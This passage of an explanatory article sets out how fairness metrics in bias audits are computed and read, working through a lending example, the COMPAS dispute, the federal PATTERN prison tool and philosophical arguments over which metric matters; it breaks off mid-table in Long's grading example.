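# Interpreting fairness metrics and bias audit results in high-stakes decisions

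## What a bias audit computes

A bias audit compares a decision system's results or errors between groups of people. The system may be a credit-scoring model, a hospital's risk alert, software that ranks job applicants, or a rule that officials apply by hand. The groups are usually protected groups, defined by a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The auditor compares the groups using a fairness metric, a number computed from decisions and often from outcomes.

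Researchers on educational and employment tests worked out several of today's fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, credits T. Anne Cleary with the first influential one. In 1966, she asked whether knowing a student's race helped to predict their college grades when their test score was already known. Interest in these criteria faded by the end of the 1970s but returned in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.

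A bias audit compares how a model treats different groups. To audit a lender's loan model, for example, an analyst needs the decision on each applicant and the group to which each applicant belongs. Many metrics also require the later outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The analyst counts the cases, turns the counts into rates and compares the rates between groups as a ratio or a difference. The result is a single number, such as 0.83. Judging whether that number is good or bad requires a cut-off from outside the calculation, such as a regulator's rule of thumb, a contract or the lender's own policy. The analyst then reports the result to someone who must make a decision, such as a compliance officer who must approve the model or a hospital committee that must choose whether to switch on an alert. The report they receive may say only "pass" and omit the counts.

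### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan. The lender approves 50 people, and 45 of them repay. In group B, 40 people would repay. The lender approves 35, and 30 of them repay.

The favourable decision here is approval, so "positive" means approved. The model tries to predict repayment. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive (TP), and one who defaults is a false positive (FP). A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative (FN), and one who would have defaulted is a true negative (TN).

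| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 (TP) | 5 (FP) | 30 (TP) | 5 (FP) |
| Refused | 15 (FN) | 35 (TN) | 10 (FN) | 55 (TN) |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts, with *n* standing for the number of applicants in a group.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
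| Base rate (repayment) | (TP + FN) / *n* | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / *n* | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 85.7% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 70% | 84.6% |

**Impact ratio.** The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Lenders call a similar figure the adverse impact ratio. Researchers call exact equality of selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity. Some also call it "disparate impact", an unfortunate choice because in law that phrase refers to a claim that a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

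The usual cut-off is the four-fifths rule from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Its guidelines on employee selection generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). The agency has recently moved to withdraw much of that text, and the National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action. Group B's ratio of 0.70 is below the cut-off. The lender could have reached 0.80 by approving five more people in group B. It could also have met the cut-off by refusing seven more people in group A, since 35 / 43 is 0.81, but this would not have helped anyone in group B.

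The EEOC allows two exceptions to the rule. A gap smaller than one fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which tells employers how to audit hiring software, contains an invented example that happens to show why the second exception matters. Several employers using the same tool select a combined 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, just under the 0.8 threshold. If any one of the employers had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

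**Equal opportunity and equalized odds.** Of the people who would repay, the lender approves 45 of 60 in group A and 30 of 40 in group B, which is 75% in both. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) defines equality of opportunity as this condition, an equal true positive rate in every group. The model passes this test exactly even though it fails the four-fifths rule, because group B has fewer people who would repay. This result will satisfy readers who think the lender owes equal treatment to people who would repay, but not those who think the two groups should get loans at similar rates.

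Equalized odds, also called separation, is a stricter condition that requires the false positive rate to match as well. The lender does not meet it, because it approves 5 of the 40 applicants in group A who would default (12.5%) and 5 of the 60 in group B (8.3%). The gap seems minor when expressed as a difference of about 4 percentage points, but when expressed as a ratio of 0.67 it seems worse than the gap in approvals.

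**Predictive parity** holds when people who receive the positive decision have the outcome equally often in every group. In group A, 90% of approved applicants repay, and in group B, 85.7% do. Whether that gap is small depends on what a default costs. *Classification* gives the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That lender would gain 45 units and lose 30 on group A's loans, but would gain 30 and lose 30 on group B's, breaking even.

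*Fairness Metrics* (2020) defines predictive parity as equal positive predictive values, but notes that some authors also require equal negative predictive values. In the lending example, the negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 70% in group A and 84.6% in group B. A finding of "predictive parity within five points" in an audit report could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Equalized odds and predictive parity also generally exclude each other when base rates differ and the model makes errors, so a lender usually cannot satisfy both. This conflict was central to the COMPAS dispute.

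### Which outcome counts as positive

Models in medicine and policing usually predict something bad, such as illness or rearrest, so a positive decision means flagging someone. The true positive rate is then the share flagged among people with the outcome, and the false positive rate is the share flagged among people without it. Many lenders also call default the positive outcome.

Under that convention, a refusal in the lending example counts as a flag. The 15 people in group A and 10 in group B whom the lender refused although they would have repaid change from false negatives to false positives. The loans are the same, but the lender's 75% approval rate for good borrowers in both groups now appears in the report as an equal false positive rate of 25%. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion, and the chapter's own credit-score case describes the false positive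 rate in words that fit the false negative rate. Readers should check which decision and which outcome the auditor labelled positive before comparing an audit's figures with those from another source.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most models produce a score, and the operating threshold is the score at which the output becomes a decision or an alert. In statistical theory, the best threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error. If a default loses six units and a repaid loan earns one, a loan to a person with repayment probability *p* has an expected value of *p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds six sevenths, or about 86%. A lender that lost less on each default would set a lower threshold. Every rate in the table above except the base rate could then change, even though the model stayed the same.

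*Classification* analyses Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on the credit scores of 174,047 people. The outcome was serious delinquency, such as a payment 90 days late. When the analysts set thresholds to maximise profit, allowing them to differ between groups, the true positive rate for Asian people was twice that for Black people. When they set thresholds to equalise acceptance rates, the false positive rate for Black people was more than three times that for Asian people. Both results came from the same scores, so an audit result applies to a model at a particular threshold. A bank that changes the threshold after the audit is using a different system from the one audited.

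Calibration is the metric for the score itself. It holds when a given score corresponds to the same observed outcome rate in every group. With *Y* = 1 for repayment, *R* for the score and *A* for the group, the condition is that

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = b)

for every score *r* and every pair of groups a and b. If 80 of every 100 group A applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, then 80 of every 100 group B applicants with that score should repay too. A stricter version adds that the observed rate must equal the score. The difference is small in practice: a lender whose scores meet the looser condition can meet the stricter one by relabelling them.

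A model trained only to predict well tends to be roughly calibrated by group, provided that its inputs reveal group membership, directly or indirectly. Good calibration may therefore reflect ordinary modelling competence more than any effort to be fair. Even when scores are perfectly calibrated for two groups, the groups can differ in positive predictive value once the lender applies a threshold, because one group may have more people far above the threshold and the other more people just over it.

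### What the auditor has to know

The metrics differ in how much data they need, which probably influences which ones appear in reports as much as any theory does. The impact ratio needs only decisions and group labels. Comparing repayment among approved applicants also requires their outcomes, which a lender will have in time. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that calibration and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, require the true outcome for everyone, including people who received a negative prediction. In the example, 25 of the refused applicants would have repaid, but a real lender could not identify them from its records because it never lent to them. The example supplies the reassuring true positive rate of 75% in both groups, whereas a bank would have to estimate it.

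Hospitals have the advantage of seeing whether a patient without an alert fell ill. But the formulas treat the outcome as fixed, whatever the system predicts, and an alert that leads to treatment may prevent the illness it predicted. The audit then counts the patient as a false positive.

The metrics also cannot identify the cause of a disparity. That takes other evidence, and more data of the same kind would not help. The lending table has eight counts, one for each combination of group, decision and outcome, and they determine every metric built on those decisions. Two lenders could produce identical counts, and therefore identical audit results, one because a loan officer distrusts group B and the other because group B has lower incomes after decades of unequal pay.

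### Audit, self-test, assurance, certification

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who relies on the result.

- An audit, in the vocabulary of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), is a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set beforehand.
- A self-test, in US credit law, is a study that a lender designs specifically to check its own compliance and that produces information its loan records do not contain, under CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
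- An assurance opinion is an independent auditor's conclusion on whether a system meets stated criteria, a practice that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts from financial auditing.
- A certification is a formal statement by an authorised outside body that something meets a stated standard; the ISO/IEC wording in Gaia-X's *Certification* is "third-party attestation".

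Many bias audits fit the ISO/IEC definition of an audit poorly. New York's rule requires employers to have impact ratios calculated and to publish them, but it sets no minimum ratio for a tool. ISO/IEC defines testing as measuring a characteristic by a fixed procedure. Testing becomes an audit in the stricter sense when there is a requirement to test against, so a reader who sees "audited" should ask what the requirement was. Even a certificate does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, according to the ISO/IEC text in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

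A lender's self-test typically sends fictitious applicants to a branch, often in matched pairs, to see whether staff treat them differently. A statistical analysis of existing loan files, like the one in the 200-applicant example, does not qualify as a self-test. If a self-test reveals a likely violation and the lender corrects it, government agencies and applicants generally cannot obtain the results to prove a breach of the credit discrimination law. This rule does not protect the results of a loan-file analysis.

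An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, work by a consultant who acts for a company and under its control counts as the company's own assessment.

### Who commissions audits, and who reads them

In banking, the lender usually commissions the evaluation of its models. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* classifies the model evaluations that the Federal Reserve called for in a 2011 supervisory letter as self-assessment, whether the bank's own staff or contractors carry them out. The bank's risk and compliance staff, who must decide whether to use a model, read the results first, followed by the government examiners who supervise the bank.

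Who runs the audit varies more in healthcare. A developer may test its model before sale, a hospital may test it on its own patients, and university researchers with access to medical records may test it years later. Hospital committees and clinicians read the results, as do medical device regulators for some products. Committees and clinicians often want to know whether the model's alerts will miss more patients in one group than in another on their own wards.

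The best-known audit in criminal justice is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which neither the courts nor the developer commissioned. The developer responded with a statistical defence. Police forces, by contrast, commission laboratory tests of facial recognition. The results of these audits go to police chiefs, judges, defence lawyers, legislators and the press, who may use the same figures for opposite purposes.

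*A Framework for Assurance Audits* reports that most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality. US credit law also discourages disclosure, because a lender that voluntarily publishes its self-test results loses the legal protection for them.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires the summary to show the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category of sex and race, and for combinations of the two. For tools that only score people, employers replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.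 Employers may not use an auditor who helped build or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They must keep the summary on their website for at least six months after they last use the tool.

Outsiders can therefore check hiring audits, which they can rarely do with a bank's. But the rule does not require data on job performance, so the published summaries need not include a true positive rate or a predictive value. The most accessible evidence on bias audits consists largely of impact ratios, which can be computed without such data.

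## Why accurate metrics gave opposite verdicts on COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that began the dispute, reported that the tool's developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, answered either by defendants or from their criminal records, and kept the calculations secret. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion and replied with its own statistics. Both sides' central figures can be calculated from the same table of counts, but they support opposite conclusions for an arithmetic reason that affects most bias audits.

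### One table, two readings

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* studied Broward County, Florida, because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored there in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county assessed before trial. They looked up criminal records through April 1, 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases at random, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

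A person counted as a reoffender if they had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The reporters took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Arrest is only a stand-in for crime, but both sides used it.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted medium and high scores as flags because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in those scores than in low ones. They had two years of data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

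| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

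ProPublica based its case on the two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe looked at the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so a flag gave a judge about the same reason to expect a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. This is called predictive parity, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes it as the core of the company's reply. A separate group of critics, Flores and colleagues, argued that the proper test was calibration and found that COMPAS passed. Chouldechova checked both claims on the Broward data and found that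 the scores were approximately calibrated and that predictive parity held at the reporters' cut-off and at every higher one.

The two sides also roughly agreed on how well COMPAS ranks people, measured by how often a defendant who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't. An earlier Northpointe study had put this figure at 69% for white and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica found 62.5% and 62.3%, which are lower but just as even. Its article also reported the 63% and 59%, and called them roughly the same. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the rhetoric of the debate, lists the choice of classification error first among the rhetorical strategies.

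Northpointe's position is weaker under the stricter definition of predictive parity, which also compares negative predictive values. Low scores were correct for 71% of the white defendants who received them and 65% of the Black defendants who did. This six-point gap is larger than the gap in positive predictive value but far smaller than the gaps in the error rates.

### Criticism of the data and the cut-off

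Northpointe accused ProPublica's reporters of mixing samples and methods in a way that made COMPAS look less accurate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the reporters had used the most complete data each technique allowed. According to the response, one analysis needed a full two years of records on each person, while another took time into account and could include people with shorter records.

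Other critics thought the cut-off was too low and would have flagged only people who scored above 7. When the reporters had tried this earlier, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rose from about two to about three, so either side could cite the result. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She added that such a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, because a higher cut-off misses more reoffenders.

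Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake in the two-year reoffending files, which many other researchers had used. Because the records ended on April 1, 2016, nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values, the figures that Northpointe relied on. The mistake does not affect the false positive rate, which made the headlines, because that rate uses only people who did not reoffend.

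*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the Harvard Data Science Review, disputes the reporters' separate finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. That figure came from a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. The article tries to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula from public data. It concludes that the score does not change with age in a straight line, and that after subtracting the estimated age component, the rest does not necessarily depend on race. It also raises the suspicion that COMPAS scores often contain calculation errors. These are good reasons to distrust claims about what is inside COMPAS, including the 45% figure, but they do not undermine the table, because an auditor can count errors without knowing the formula.

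### Why the two readings had to conflict

The conflict would have remained with perfect data. Take a group of *n* people of whom a share *p* reoffend. If the tool flags a share TPR of the reoffenders, there are *n* × *p* × TPR true positives. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the *n* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

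FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This equation, Chouldechova's identity, holds however the tool works, and it applies equally to a judge who decides by instinct. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first term differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in each of two groups of 300 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

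| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| Flagged, reoffend | 105 | 63 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 70 | 42 |
| False positive rate | 70/150 = 47% | 42/210 = 20% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes also fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

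The designer can only shift the disparity from one metric to another. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping PPV at 0.6, the tool could flag only 75 people in that group, 45 who reoffend and 30 who do not. It would then flag 30% of reoffenders in that group and 70% in the other. A more accurate tool could still flag 105 reoffenders in the first group while flagging only 30 people who do not reoffend. Both error rates would then match across the groups, but the tool would no longer satisfy predictive parity, because 78% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second.

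In Broward County, the first term of the identity was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, the Black false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times the white rate, but it was 1.9 times as high. The ratio was higher mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Given predictive parity, the difference in base rates made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but defenders of COMPAS overstate their case if they attribute the whole gap to base rates.

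The gap in false positive rates can also have consequences, whatever its cause. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives flagged defendants one penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag added 12 months, the Broward rates would give Black defendants who did not reoffend about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not. She limits the argument to flags that bring a penalty. A flag may be a benefit in probation services that use risk scores to decide who gets extra help.

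### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of *v*, a share *v* have the outcome. This is the stricter version of calibration.
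- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. By the theorem, a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

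A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or

(1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*).

With a base rate of 0.5, *y* must equal 1 − *x*. With a base rate of 0.3, *y* must equal 3/7 × (1 − *x*). Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

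No one predicts rearrest perfectly, so equal base rates are the exception that matters in practice. They make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give everyone the same score, which would be useless for making decisions. A real tool can still fail one or more of the conditions when base rates are equal, and its developer cannot attribute that failure to the theorem.

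Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can meet the three conditions approximately only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The smaller the margin allowed, the closer the predictions must be to perfect or the base rates to equal. For a tool with a cut-off, Chouldechova's identity can translate a tolerance of, say, five percentage points into an allowable gap in base rates, which Kleinberg's general result cannot. Base rates of 42% and 40%, with PPV at 0.6 and TPR at 0.7 in both groups, give false positive rates of 34% and 31%, a difference many auditors would accept. The Broward base rates of 51% and 39% are much harder to accommodate. If COMPAS had made errors on Black defendants at the same rates as on white defendants, its PPV would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. That tool would pass on every measure if the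 auditor allowed gaps of up to 12 points, but would fail on PPV if the auditor allowed only five.

Dropping a condition altogether permits much more. The tool in the example of 300 people has exact predictive parity and exactly equal true positive rates, but its false positive rates differ. An auditor who tested only for equal opportunity and predictive parity would report that the tool passed both tests.

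If a report finds predictive parity between groups whose base rates differ, at least one error rate must also differ, whether or not the auditor reported it. A reader can calculate each group's false positive rate from its base rate, PPV and true positive rate. If a developer cites the impossibility theorem to excuse a gap in error rates, the same calculation shows how much of the gap base rates account for. It cannot determine which metric should count, because that depends on ethics, law and what happens to the people flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one.

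### How the US government tests its own tool

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to build a risk tool for federal prisons and to review and validate it every year. Staff use the tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), to place each prisoner in one of four risk categories. Eligible prisoners generally earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days, and those who stay in the two lowest risk categories earn 15.

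The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside consultants for the latest review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The consultants counted anyone in the two highest risk categories as flagged, and any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years as reoffending. The figures below are for men on the general recidivism tool. The last column compares men with the same score. A negative number means that the group reoffended less often than white men with that score, so PATTERN overpredicted its risk.

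| Men | Base rate | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% | −4.3 points |
| Native American | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% | +12.5 points |
| Asian | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% | −9.3 points |

COMPAS's defenders could point to a metric on which it passed, but PATTERN's defenders cannot cite positive predictive value for Black men, because a flag is less reliable for them than for white men. Black men who do not reoffend are also more than twice as likely to be flagged as white men who do not reoffend. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate only about 1.3 times the white rate.

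The comparison between Hispanic and white men is more informative, although the gaps are smaller, because the base rates are almost identical and the impossibility theorem can therefore explain little of the gaps. The PPV is lower for Hispanic men, and both error rates are higher. Base rates cannot explain the disparity between Black and white women at all. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% against 34%), so they should have had the lower false positive rate if the tool worked equally well for both groups. Their false positive rate was higher (13% against 11%), and their PPV was lower (54% against 63%).

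PATTERN underpredicts reoffending by Native American men, and more than half of those it placed in the lower categories reoffended. Its general tool overpredicts risk for Black men, but on its separate tool for violent crime, Black men reoffended about five points more often than white men with the same score.

The National Institute of Justice reported all these error rates but did not base its verdict on them. Citing Chouldechova and others, it noted that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. It gave priority to what it calls differential prediction, the comparison in the last column, because the field currently emphasizes it. This comparison tests calibration, the criterion Flores and colleagues used to defend COMPAS. PATTERN fails the test, which the institute calls a form of racial bias and its leading concern about the tool.

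The same review describes PATTERN as a strong and valid predictor. That finding is about ranking. Given one person who reoffends and one who does not, PATTERN gives the first a higher score about three times in four. Both findings can be true because a tool can rank people well within every group and still give scores that mean different things in different groups.

Between people released in fiscal year 2018 and those released in 2019, overprediction grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points for Black women and also grew for Black men, but it fell from about six points to just over four for Hispanic men. In 2022 the Department of Justice changed the cut-offs between risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Changing the cut-offs affects who is flagged, but it cannot make a given score mean the same thing in each group. That would require different scoring or different outcome data. The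 Bureau of Prisons is trying to obtain reconviction records to use instead of rearrest records.

In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it too soon to tell whether that would work. GAO's *Federal Prisons* credits the department with validating the tool as the law requires, but also reports that the racial and ethnic biases have persisted. It names the August 2024 review as the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list of these reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, showed nothing newer that month. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, after everyone in the latest review had left prison, so the consultants calculated the scores retrospectively. As of January 2026, all the official evidence on PATTERN and race therefore came from scores that had played no part in anyone's release. The following review was to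 be the first to include people whom staff had scored before release.

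## What equal rates do and do not say about justice and law

When base rates differ, an auditor needs an ethical argument to decide which metric matters most. Supporters of equal selection rates appeal to past injustice. Supporters of equal error rates want groups to share the burden of mistakes, and supporters of calibration want a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Philosophers and legal scholars have found problems with all three arguments. US courts apply a different test, in which showing a disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case.

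### The ethical case for each metric

The argument for equal selection rates is based on injustice that precedes the decision. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) describes a college that admits students purely on grades and test scores. The college treats similar applicants alike, but Black and white children in the US do not have equal educational opportunities, so its standard perpetuates the inequality. On this view, equal selection rates would stop the college from perpetuating the earlier injustice.

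Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that many researchers reject this criterion because it ignores base rates. Even a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would fail it if the groups' base rates differed. This objection will not persuade anyone who thinks the difference in base rates is itself the injustice, but they still have to say how much correction to demand. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses Amazon's 2016 choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. The company said it based the choice on efficiency and cost. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan considers this unjust, but asks how much of the country's past injustice a retailer must remedy and who should decide. He thinks the question belongs to democratic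 politics, because people can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

The argument for equal error rates is that if two defendants will not reoffend, it seems unfair for one to face a higher risk of a false alarm because of race. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Much of the dispute is about which features those are. The principle supports equal error rates if detention is justified by what a defendant will do, and something closer to calibration if it is justified by the risk a judge can see at the time.

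The argument for calibration is about evidence. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a score of 8 that means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 has a 20% chance of being wrong about each white defendant and a 40% chance for each Black defendant. This has the same effect as using accurate scores and openly setting a lower bar for detaining Black defendants.

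Calibrated scores can still be unfair. Suppose half of a group of 100 defendants have a 10% risk of rearrest and the other half have a 50% risk. A tool that ignored the records distinguishing them could give everyone a score of 30%, and the scores would be calibrated because 30 of the 100 would be rearrested. A court that detained anyone above 25% would then jail all 100, including the 50 low-risk defendants. Long accepts that calibration is not enough, because people can also object to a tool that is less accurate than it needs to be.

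### Hedden's coins

Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argues that at most one of them, calibration, is necessary for fairness. His argument rests on an imaginary case in which nobody could reasonably allege bias.

Everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B, also at random. An algorithm uses the number on each coin's label as the risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

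Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled. Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
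| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm fails every criterion except calibration. The impossibility theorems cannot explain this, because the base rates are equal. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have probabilities closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict.

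Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. He allows that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also accepts that failing one of the other ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, for example when an algorithm fails because it relies on a stand-in for group membership.

Unlike a randomly assigned room, race affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police, and so affects the data about them. Hedden agrees, but says that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden, accepts this for decision systems in general. However, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, it argues that the criteria are still relevant to some of the most widely used systems, and might even be necessary for them. A coin's label gives that coin's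 own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score is an estimate from other people with similar records, and those records partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

Hedden's coin example is only a partial defence for organisations that fail an audit. A harder mix of cases in one group could explain a gap in error rates between groups with equal base rates, but not a failure of calibration, the one criterion that Hedden retains. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, fails that criterion.

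### Do unequal error rates treat people unfairly?

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and predictive parity are poorly suited to measuring fairness, because they help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Her example is an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. We can't tell whether the exam is unfair to men without knowing whether its mistakes raise or lower their grades.

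She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which can indicate how a system weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security staff search many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent person. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the tool's designers worried more about missing reoffenders among Black defendants and more about false alarms among white defendants.

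Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead, because different base rates can produce unequal ratios even if a tool weighs mistakes identically for everyone. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate. The data may be inaccurate, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that Black defendants more often left early because their schools were worse. A tool that uses schooling would then treat them worse because others treated them unfairly in the past, an effect Hellman calls compounding injustice.

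Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and a false positive is a B given to a paper that deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
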